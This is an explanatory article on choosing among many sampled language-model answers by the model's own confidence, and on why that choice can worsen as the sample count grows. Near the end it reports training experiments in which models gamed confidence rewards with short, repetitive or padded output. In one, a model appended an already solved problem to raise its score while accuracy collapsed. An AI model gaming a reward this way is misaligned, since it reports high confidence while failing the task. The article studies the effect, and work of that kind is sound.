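# How choosing the most confident answer fails as the number of samples grows

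## How a model's confidence picks one answer from many

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The method usually called best-of-N draws N answers to a question and keeps one. N is the sample budget.

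Picking the right answer requires a way to tell good answers from bad. A programmer can run tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, but most questions have no such check. One substitute is a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. Another, which takes much less compute, is the model's own confidence, a single number per answer that summarises the probabilities the model computed while writing it. Most-confident selection returns the answer with the highest confidence. A bigger pool will contain more right answers, but also more wrong answers with unusually high confidence. Since the rule returns only the top-ranked answer, drawing more samples may not help.

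### Drawing the answers

Suppose someone asks a model how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The correct answer is 95. The model has so far written "9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes, then", and its probabilities for the next token are 0.6 for "35", 0.3 for "45" and 0.1 for "25". If it samples the next token directly from these probabilities, it will write "35" 60% of the time.

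Two settings, temperature and truncation, change the probabilities used in the draw. Temperature, t, raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one. At t = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as t approaches zero the draw always gives the top token, which is greedy decoding. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus (or top-p) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, only "35" and "45" remain in this example, with probabilities of two thirds and one third. Truncation is useful because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens whose probabilities are tiny individually but too large in total. Without it, a long text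 will sooner or later include a token that makes no sense and then continue from it.

A trace is one complete response, including the reasoning and the final answer. Here are five traces for the train question, with figures made up so that the selection rules disagree. The rules would often agree on an easy question.

| Trace | Text | Tokens | Sequence log-probability | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
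|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes, then 35 more: 95 | 16 | −4.80 | −0.30 | 1.35 |
| B | 9:40 to 11:40 is 120 minutes, less 25: 95 | 16 | −6.40 | −0.40 | 1.49 |
| C | 75 | 2 | −1.60 | −0.80 | 2.23 |
| D | 11:15 minus 9:40 is 1:75, which makes 135 | 15 | −2.25 | −0.15 | 1.16 |
| E | 20 minutes to 10:00, 60 to 11:00, 15 more: 95 | 20 | −9.00 | −0.45 | 1.57 |

### Scores from the tokens that the model wrote

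Write $x$ for the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for a trace of $n$ tokens. The probability of the whole trace is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

No term in the sum can be positive, so extra tokens can only lower it. Trace C, a bare number and an end marker, comes first by this score although its individual tokens were the least likely of the five on average. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average log-probability, which removes the direct penalty on length. Perplexity is its exponential with the sign reversed:

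$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair coin toss. Ranking answers by low perplexity always gives the same order as ranking them by high average log-probability, and both put D first in the table.

If $s$ stands for any confidence score and $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ for the traces, most-confident selection returns

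$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le N} s\left(x, y^{(i)}\right).$$

In the example, choosing the most confident trace returns 75 under one score and 135 under the other. Three of the five traces end in 95, but they reach it through different steps, and each wording has only a small share of the total probability. A trace's score does not depend on how many other traces share its answer.

### Scores from the whole distribution

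The formulas above use only the probability of the token that came up. Other scores use the full next-token distribution, including all the tokens that did not. Token entropy at position $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} p_i(j) \log p_i(j),$$

where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely, so a score based on it takes the negative and averages over the trace.

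Self-certainty also measures how far the distribution lies from uniform. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, defined it for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens as

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \cdot p_i(j)\big).$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's, averaged over positions. KL divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. In the direction that Kang and colleagues chose, every token in the vocabulary has the same weight, $1/V$, however improbable it is. The divergence in the other direction, from the model's distribution to the uniform one, equals $\log V - H_i$ and would rank traces exactly as entropy does.

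A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the consequence. Suppose the model writes the top token under each of two distributions, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.0299, 0.00005, 0.00005). The log-probability of that token is −0.03 in both cases, and entropy differs only a little, at 0.17 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Self-certainty, however, rises from about 2.08 to 4.45, even though the second most likely token is three times as likely in the second distribution. The score more than doubles because the probabilities of two tokens that the model would almost never write fall from 0.01 to 0.00005 each.

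Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the name self-certainty for a related quantity that leaves most of those tokens out. Their token confidence is the negative mean log-probability of only the $k$ likeliest tokens,

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i(j),$$

and their trace score is its average. With $k = 2$, the four-token example reverses: 2.32 for the first distribution and 1.77 for the second. Two experiments can therefore both report results for "self-certainty" while ranking the same traces in opposite orders. There is a practical trap as well. Nucleus and top-k sampling set the probability of every discarded token to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so full self-certainty makes sense only on the distribution before truncation.

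All these scores average over a whole trace, so a short stretch of low confidence barely changes them. If a 20,000-token trace has a token confidence of 9 for 2,048 tokens and 15 everywhere else, its average is still 14.4. Fu and colleagues therefore compute confidence over sliding windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens. Lowest group confidence is the value of the worst window, which is 9 in this example. Bottom-10% confidence averages the worst tenth of the windows. Tail confidence averages the last stretch of tokens, on the view that a long chain of thought often deteriorates near its end, where the answer is. Some methods use these local scores to discard weak traces before a vote.

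Two other kinds of confidence come from questioning the model or from a probe, rather than from summarising token probabilities along the trace. Stated confidence is either the percentage the model outputs when asked how confident it is, or the probability it assigns to the token "yes" when asked whether its answer is right. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's hidden states (its internal activations) to predict whether an answer is correct.

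### Votes, coverage and calibration

The main rival to most-confident selection ignores confidence altogether. Majority voting, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced under the name self-consistency, extracts the final answer from each trace and returns the most frequent one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(y^{(i)}) = a\big]$$

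The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the train example, 95 wins with three votes. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual intuition that several lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while faulty ones lead to different wrong answers. This assumption about errors fails on questions where most traces make the same mistake.

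Wang and colleagues also provided early evidence on whether weighting votes by confidence helps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-normalised probability gave 74.1%, no better than the unweighted vote. They found that the normalised probabilities were close together, so they hardly separated the model's correct solutions from its wrong ones. Weighting by the probability of the whole sequence lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Both results come from weighted votes on one 2022 model, and choosing the single most confident answer can give different results.

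No selection rule can return a correct answer that is not in the pool. Coverage, also called pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one of N traces is correct. Researchers usually draw one large pool and compute coverage for smaller budgets from it. If $C$ of $N$ traces are correct, the chance that a random $k$ of them include a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k},$$

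which for the five traces above and $k = 2$ comes to 0.9. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best that majority voting or a reward model could do went from 40.50% to 41.41%. The correct answers were in the pool and the selectors did not find them, which is the gap that a good confidence score would have to close.

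How good a score is can mean two things. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Their summary measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, each bin weighted by its size:

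$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If 60 answers have a mean confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them (75%) are right, while another 40 have a mean confidence of 0.6 and 24 (60%) are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A log-probability or a self-certainty of 4.45 is not a probability of being right, so calculating the ECE requires first converting it into one by fitting a curve to questions with known answers.

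The other meaning is ranking, which is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The five train traces form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. Average log-probability orders three of the six correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, and sequence log-probability orders none correctly. Any conversion that preserves the order of the scores, such as a rising calibration curve, changes the ECE but not the AUROC.

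### The Goodhart curve

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect for reward models. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then drew $n$ answers per prompt, kept the one that the proxy scored highest, and recorded its gold score. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and later fell, which is the Goodhart curve. They measured the strength of selection by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary samples, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ before taking the root. The gold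 score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples, and found that more training data also helps, but slowly, as the highest gain at any $n$ grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons.

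The distance formula depends only on the number of samples, so it also applies to selection on confidence, at least as an upper limit when scores tie. Optimisation pressure grows slowly under best-of-N. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2, so an experiment that stops at 64 samples may end well before any peak. The curve can also appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the form Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with quality judged by GPT-4. These results don't establish a Goodhart curve for confidence, because the experiments optimised against learned preferences. Token probability is a different sort of proxy, and the quantity that may rise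 and fall is correctness rather than a gold score.

### Cost and access

People use confidence to choose answers because it takes little extra computation. The model already computes its token distributions to generate text, and Kang and colleagues say that calculating self-certainty adds almost no computation. They point out that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the language model, and that its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Confidence can also be used when majority voting can't. For example, two correct computer programs rarely match character for character, so a vote can't count them as the same answer, but each program still has a confidence score.

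This method requires access to the token probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has but customers of the large commercial models often lack. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user switched reasoning off to get them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the log-probability field of its OpenAI-compatible interface as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, a user reports getting log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

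Some confidence scores can't be computed when an API returns only part of the token distribution. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, notes that OpenAI's API returns at most the 20 most likely tokens per position, out of a vocabulary of more than 200,000. Those tokens are enough to compute the top-k confidence of Fu and colleagues for $k$ up to 20, and average log-probability can be computed if the API also reports the sampled token. Self-certainty can't be computed because nearly all the terms in its sum belong to the missing tokens.

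## Why taking the most confident sample can first help and then hurt

With 1,000 samples, most-confident selection almost always returns a trace from the top 1% of the model's scores on that question. Drawing this many samples helps if traces in that top 1% are right more often than the rest. It hurts if they are right less often, even when the score predicts correctness well among the other 99%.

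### The accuracy-by-score curve

Take one question, and suppose that the model draws its N traces independently. The accuracy-by-score curve, $g(s)$, is the probability that a trace is right given that its confidence score is $s$. Coming first in the pool reveals nothing about a trace beyond its score, so the accuracy of most-confident selection is the average of $g$ at the highest score drawn:

$$A_N = \mathbb{E}\big[g(S_{\max})\big], \qquad S_{\max} = \max_{1 \le i \le N} s\left(x, y^{(i)}\right)$$

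An extra sample can raise the highest score but never lower it. So if $g$ always rises with the score, accuracy never falls as N grows, and if $g$ always falls, accuracy never rises. If $g$ rises to a peak and then falls, accuracy can improve while the top score is still approaching the peak, but it declines once the top score is usually past it.

Percentiles make this more precise. Let $u$ be the probability that a fresh trace for the same question scores lower than a given one. All N traces fall below percentile $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the winner's percentile has density $N u^{N-1}$, the form that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use for best-of-N. If $g$ is a smooth function of $u$, integration by parts gives the effect of one more sample:

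$$A_{N+1} - A_N = \int_0^1 g'(u)\, u^N (1-u)\, du$$

The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so whether the eleventh sample helps or hurts depends mainly on the slope of $g$ around the 91st percentile. For the 1,001st sample, it depends mainly on the slope around the 99.9th percentile. As $N$ grows without limit, accuracy approaches the value of $g$ at the top of the score range, regardless of the shape of $g$ at lower scores.

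The same integral implies that accuracy can't change direction more often than $g$ does. Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They state as a theorem that these are the only possibilities for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong, because it requires $g$ to turn at most once. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) contains a counterexample, in a proof about the resources needed to measure such curves. In this construction, the chance of a correct answer can alternate between slightly above and slightly below 50% from one narrow band of scores to the next. Accuracy then alternates between above and below 50% at N = 1, 16, 256 and so on.

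### Scores that follow bell curves

Suppose that a share $p$ of the traces is right, that their scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and that the scores of wrong traces follow another with mean $\mu_W$ and standard deviation $\sigma_W$. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a trace with score $s$ is right:

$$\log\frac{g(s)}{1-g(s)} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_R} + \frac{(s-\mu_W)^2}{2\sigma_W^2} - \frac{(s-\mu_R)^2}{2\sigma_R^2}$$

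With equal spreads, the $s^2$ terms cancel and leave a straight line with slope $(\mu_R - \mu_W)/\sigma^2$. As long as right traces score higher on average, the odds increase with $s$, so more samples always help and accuracy approaches 1.

If wrong traces have the wider spread, the $s^2$ terms no longer cancel and the log-odds follow a parabola that opens downwards. The peak is at

$$s^* = \frac{\mu_R\sigma_W^2 - \mu_W\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_W^2 - \sigma_R^2},$$

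and above it $g$ falls towards zero. Accuracy eventually does the same. A higher mean for the right traces moves the peak up and delays the decline, but doesn't prevent it.

In this comparison, half the traces are right, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half are wrong, with mean 0. The two rows differ only in the spread of the wrong traces.

| Standard deviation of wrong traces | AUROC | N = 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
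|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The two scores have a similar AUROC, 0.76 against 0.71, because AUROC averages over all pairs of a right and a wrong trace, and few of those pairs involve the extremes. But the most confident of 1,000 samples is right 97% of the time with one score and 21% with the other. When right traces have the wider spread, the parabola opens upwards and accuracy may fall at first but eventually approaches 1, even if right traces score lower on average. Real scores aren't exactly normal. A log-probability, for instance, can't exceed zero, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit.

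Accuracy falls to zero only if extreme confidence is more common among wrong traces than among right ones. Noise that affects both alike does less harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) models a score as true quality plus an independent error, and proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier upper tail than quality, the expected quality of the highest-scoring items returns to the average for all items. In that model, extreme selection is no better or worse than taking one sample at random.

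### A rare group that is always wrong

A small group of traces at the top of the ranking is enough to reverse the effect of sampling. Suppose the traces for a question fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of traces | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme confidence | 0.5% | 0% |
| High confidence | 25% | 80% |
| Low confidence | 74.5% | 40% |

The winner comes from the extreme group unless all N traces miss it, which has probability $0.995^N$. It comes from the low group only if all N traces are low, with probability $0.745^N$. In the remaining cases, with probability $0.995^N - 0.745^N$, it comes from the high group. Accuracy is therefore

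$$A_N = 0 \cdot (1 - 0.995^N) + 0.8\,(0.995^N - 0.745^N) + 0.4\,(0.745^N) = 0.8\,(0.995^N) - 0.4\,(0.745^N).$$

This is a case of the general formula for grouped scores in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), where accuracy converges to that of the top group.

| N | Winner from extreme group | From high group | From low group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.745 | 0.50 |
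| 8 | 0.039 | 0.866 | 0.095 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.077 | 0.914 | 0.009 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.726 | 0.000 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.723 | 0.277 | 0.000 | 0.22 |
| 1,024 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

A trace from the high group turns up within the first few samples, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. A trace from the extreme group takes much longer to appear, but once it does, no later sample from another group can displace it. Accuracy peaks at 0.74 with 12 samples. From 95 samples on, the rule does worse than returning a single random trace. At 1,024 samples, the pool contains about 510 correct traces on average, but the rule almost never picks one.

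The score in this example has an AUROC of 0.64. Without the extreme group, the AUROC would be 0.65, but accuracy would approach 0.8 instead of zero. A small pilot could also miss the group. A sample of 100 traces contains none of its members 61% of the time, and the accuracy curve estimated from such a sample levels off near 0.8. Sarkar and Baichoo prove a general version of this difficulty. To measure accuracy to within 1/32 at every budget up to 64, an experimenter has to allow for a kind of high-scoring trace that appears only once in about 680 draws. In practice, these traces could be empty or repetitive outputs.

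### How slowly the pressure grows

The top score rises very slowly with N. For a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean at N = 100, 3.2 at 1,000 and 3.9 at 10,000. These values follow from an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which gives about 4.9 for a million draws. At these sizes, each tenfold increase in N adds less than one standard deviation.

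Score distributions other than bell curves show this slowness too. If no scores tie, each of the N traces is equally likely to have the highest score, so the last one drawn has it with probability 1/N. Doubling the number of traces changes which one scores highest with probability one half, whether the number goes from 8 to 16 or from 512 to 1,024. A plot of accuracy against the logarithm of N therefore shows the effect of selection more evenly than a plot against N.

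The KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones grows at a similar pace. The formula behind Gao and colleagues' measure of selection strength, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, gives 3.6 at N = 100, 5.9 at 1,000 and 8.2 at 10,000. It is exact for the divergence of the winner's percentile from a uniform distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound for the answers themselves, though researchers had often treated it as exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Even if best-of-N always returns the better one, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same trace twice, as is typical of long reasoning.

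The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way, along with bounds for other measures. For the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the ordinary answers to the selected ones, the bound is $N - 1 - \log N$, which is about 992 at N = 1,000. This bound is so large because selection makes most of the model's ordinary answers almost impossible.

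A simpler limit, more useful for planning an experiment, is that a group of traces can be at most N times as common among winners as among ordinary samples. A group that makes up 0.5% of samples can supply at most 8% of winners at N = 16, so a test that stops there will show little of the damage, however bad the group's answers are. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 217 sets of stored answers, each paired with a reward model or another verifier, and found no accuracy curve that ended more than 1/32 below its best value by N = 64. This is good evidence about budgets up to 64 with those scores, but much weaker evidence about a budget of 1,000.

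### Averages over easy and hard questions

Benchmarks report the average over many questions, and this average can rise and then fall even if accuracy on each question only rises or only falls. Suppose that on half of the questions, 20% of traces have the highest confidence and are always right, while the others are right 40% of the time. With $N$ samples, accuracy on these questions is $1 - 0.6\,(0.8^N)$, which rises toward 1. On the other half, 1% of traces have the highest confidence and are always wrong, while the others are right 60% of the time. Accuracy there is $0.6\,(0.99^N)$, which falls toward zero.

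| N | Rising questions | Falling questions | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Average accuracy rises and then falls, even though accuracy on each question only rises or only falls. It peaks because the gains come at smaller N than the losses. If the gains and losses were equally large and happened at the same speed, the average would be flat at every N. A reader could then conclude that selection had no effect, even though it was making the answers to half the questions reliably right and the rest reliably wrong.

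Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had analysed this effect for majority voting. Their simplest model has two possible answers per question. A share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, meaning that each call to the model is right with probability $p_1 > 1/2$, and the rest are hard, with $p_2 < 1/2$. As the number of calls grows, the vote becomes always right on easy questions and always wrong on hard ones. For an odd number of calls $K$, going from $K$ to $K+2$ raises average accuracy exactly when

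$$\alpha\,(2p_1 - 1)\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^M > (1-\alpha)\,(1-2p_2)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^M, \qquad M = \frac{K+1}{2}.$$

The left side is the gain on easy questions and the right side the loss on hard ones, up to a common factor. If $p_1 + p_2 > 1$, easy questions are further from a coin toss than hard ones are, so the vote settles them sooner and the gain shrinks faster than the loss. Average accuracy then rises and later falls, provided that there are enough easy questions for the first extra calls to help. (The theorem in the preprint has the condition on $\alpha$ the wrong way round, as the recurrence in its own proof shows.) The best number of calls is roughly

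$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

With 60% easy questions, $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, this comes to about 5. Accuracy is 0.67 with one call, 0.71 with five, and approaches 0.60 as the number of calls grows.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 on AVERITEC, a set of claims to check against evidence. As the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000, accuracy under voting rose and then fell. A large vote always got one easy claim right, because the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote always chose the wrong one. On high-school physics questions, accuracy under plain voting also rose and then fell, but it fell and then rose when the model first discarded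 the answers it judged incorrect.

In the two-answer model, voting accuracy can rise and then fall only when it is averaged over different questions, whereas the accuracy of confidence selection can also do so on a single question. A peak in a benchmark average therefore doesn't reveal whether accuracy peaked on any single question. Separate curves for each question can reveal this, if the experiment has enough samples per question. Sarkar and Baichoo plotted such curves for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of competition mathematics problems, using a reward model to score the answers. The individual curves spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, while their average rose smoothly.

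Selection also has little effect on many questions because the model almost always answers them correctly or almost always answers them incorrectly. In a new study of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Sarkar and Baichoo found that the model gpt-6-luna was either right at least 98% of the time or wrong at least 98% of the time on 58 of them. Selecting by the model's own average log-probability raised accuracy only from 0.736 to 0.767 at 64 samples, although coverage reached 0.960. Because accuracy barely changes on those 58 questions, even large changes on the others have little effect on the average.

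### What would rule out a decline

For a given question, accuracy can't fall as N grows if each trace's score equals its chance of being right. Of the question's traces with a score of 0.7, for example, exactly 70% would be right. The accuracy-by-score curve would then be $g(s) = s$, and accuracy would equal the expected highest score, which never falls as more traces are sampled. It's also enough for $g$ never to fall as the score rises, even if the scores aren't probabilities. Under either condition, accuracy can still level off below 1, for example at 0.7 if the best-scoring traces are right 70% of the time.

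The condition has to hold within each question and all the way to the top of its score range. Ordinary calibration doesn't ensure this, because it pools traces from many questions. Pooling can also make a score look better at ranking than it is. Iyengar found that a language-model verifier for software fixes had an AUROC of 0.79 across all issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, but 0.75 within an issue. Part of the pooled figure came from easier issues having higher scores on average, which doesn't help in choosing among attempts at the same issue.

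A small average error doesn't guarantee that accuracy will keep improving with N, either. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a score's error as its mean squared difference from true quality over the model's ordinary samples. They prove that even when this error is small, best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. Their framework allows for scores that come from the model itself. In the three-group example, if the extreme group has a score of 1 and is never right, it adds only 0.005 to the mean squared error, yet it determines nearly every answer at N = 1,024. When Huang, Block and colleagues tested a learned reward model on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K for several reward models.

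## Short, repetitive and unfinished outputs

In the three-group example, a few traces with extreme scores and wrong answers eventually won nearly every selection. Language models produce traces that could have the same effect. Some stop almost at once, some repeat a sentence until they run out of tokens, and others reason at length without giving an answer. Sequence log-probability, average log-probability, entropy and self-certainty don't measure whether a trace contains an answer, and each rates some kind of useless text as highly confident.

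### What each score rewards

A sequence's log-probability falls with every token, so choosing the highest-scoring output favours short ones. Suppose a translation model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token. The empty translation then has a log-probability of −6.9. If each token of a correct translation has a probability of 0.6, it subtracts 0.51, so a correct translation of 14 tokens or more scores below the empty one, and longer ones score lower still.

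Averaging removes this penalty. However, adding a token with log-probability $\ell$ to a trace of $n$ tokens with average $\bar\ell$ changes the average by

$$\frac{\ell - \bar\ell}{n+1},$$

so any token that is easier to predict than the rest of the trace raises the score, even if it adds nothing. Repeated text is ideal for this. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase repeats. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

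For example, suppose a model has written 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4. If it finishes the solution with another 500 tokens at the same average, the total is −400 and the average is −0.40. If it instead falls into a loop and writes 9,500 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each, the total is about −210 and the average is about −0.02. The loop scores higher than the finished solution on both measures. So the sum doesn't protect against loops either, although a short answer would have a higher sum than both traces.

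Entropy and self-certainty have the same weakness, because inside a loop nearly all the probability is on one token. Tail confidence is the most vulnerable of the window-based scores, because the end of the trace lies entirely within the loop. Lowest group confidence is safer, because it still equals the confidence of the least confident window before the loop.

Stock phrases and restatements of the question also have low entropy, even without repetition, because they could appear in almost any answer. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, trained translation models on transcripts of TED talks and removed part or all of each source sentence. With no source, a search for high-probability text returned "And I said, 'Well, I'm going to show you a little bit.'" With the first tenth of a sentence about a child born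 in New Delhi, it returned "a child" eight times in a row.

Experiments that use confidence as a training reward show where each score leads under stronger pressure. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to raise several confidence scores without access to correct answers. The failures matched the formulas:

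| Score | Effect of one more token | Result when He and colleagues trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Always lowers it | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Raises it if the token is easier to predict than average | Repetitive padding |
| Negative average entropy | Raises it if entropy at that position is below average | Repetitive padding |
| Self-certainty | Raises it if the distribution is further from uniform than average | Slower, gradual decline |

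*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports similar failures. Training on raw log-probability quickly shortened the answers, while training on average log-probability made them too long. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to minimise entropy ended up producing the same character in response to every prompt. Self-certainty worked better when computed with the model being trained than with a frozen copy of the original. With the frozen copy, the trained model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, and this easy text raised the average self-certainty while accuracy collapsed.

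Scores that average over tokens can favour short text too. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), every certainty reward cut responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. A comparison model trained with GRPO, a standard method, still wrote responses of about 5,300 tokens. This shortening is possible because leaving out a difficult step raises the average, just as adding an easy one does. However, training can make a model produce text that it would almost never have sampled before, so these experiments don't show how many samples selection would need to cause the same damage.

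### The likelihood trap

The classic measurement of this problem in sampled text is in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020). They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which only continues text and has no training in answering questions. Each prompt was the first 20 words of a document, and each continuation was exactly 30 tokens long. 146 crowdworkers rated the quality of 100 continuations, which the researchers picked to cover a wide range of log-probabilities.

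Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. One prompt was about the Atlanta Falcons' 4–0 start to the 2015 American football season. A reasonable continuation, which compared the team with its 2010 predecessor and then discussed one of its players, had a log-probability of −74. Another, which consisted of half a sentence followed by a word-for-word copy of the prompt, had a log-probability of −14. Both continuations have 30 tokens, so length doesn't explain the difference, and dividing by length would leave the order unchanged, at about −2.5 per token for the reasonable text and −0.5 for the copied one.

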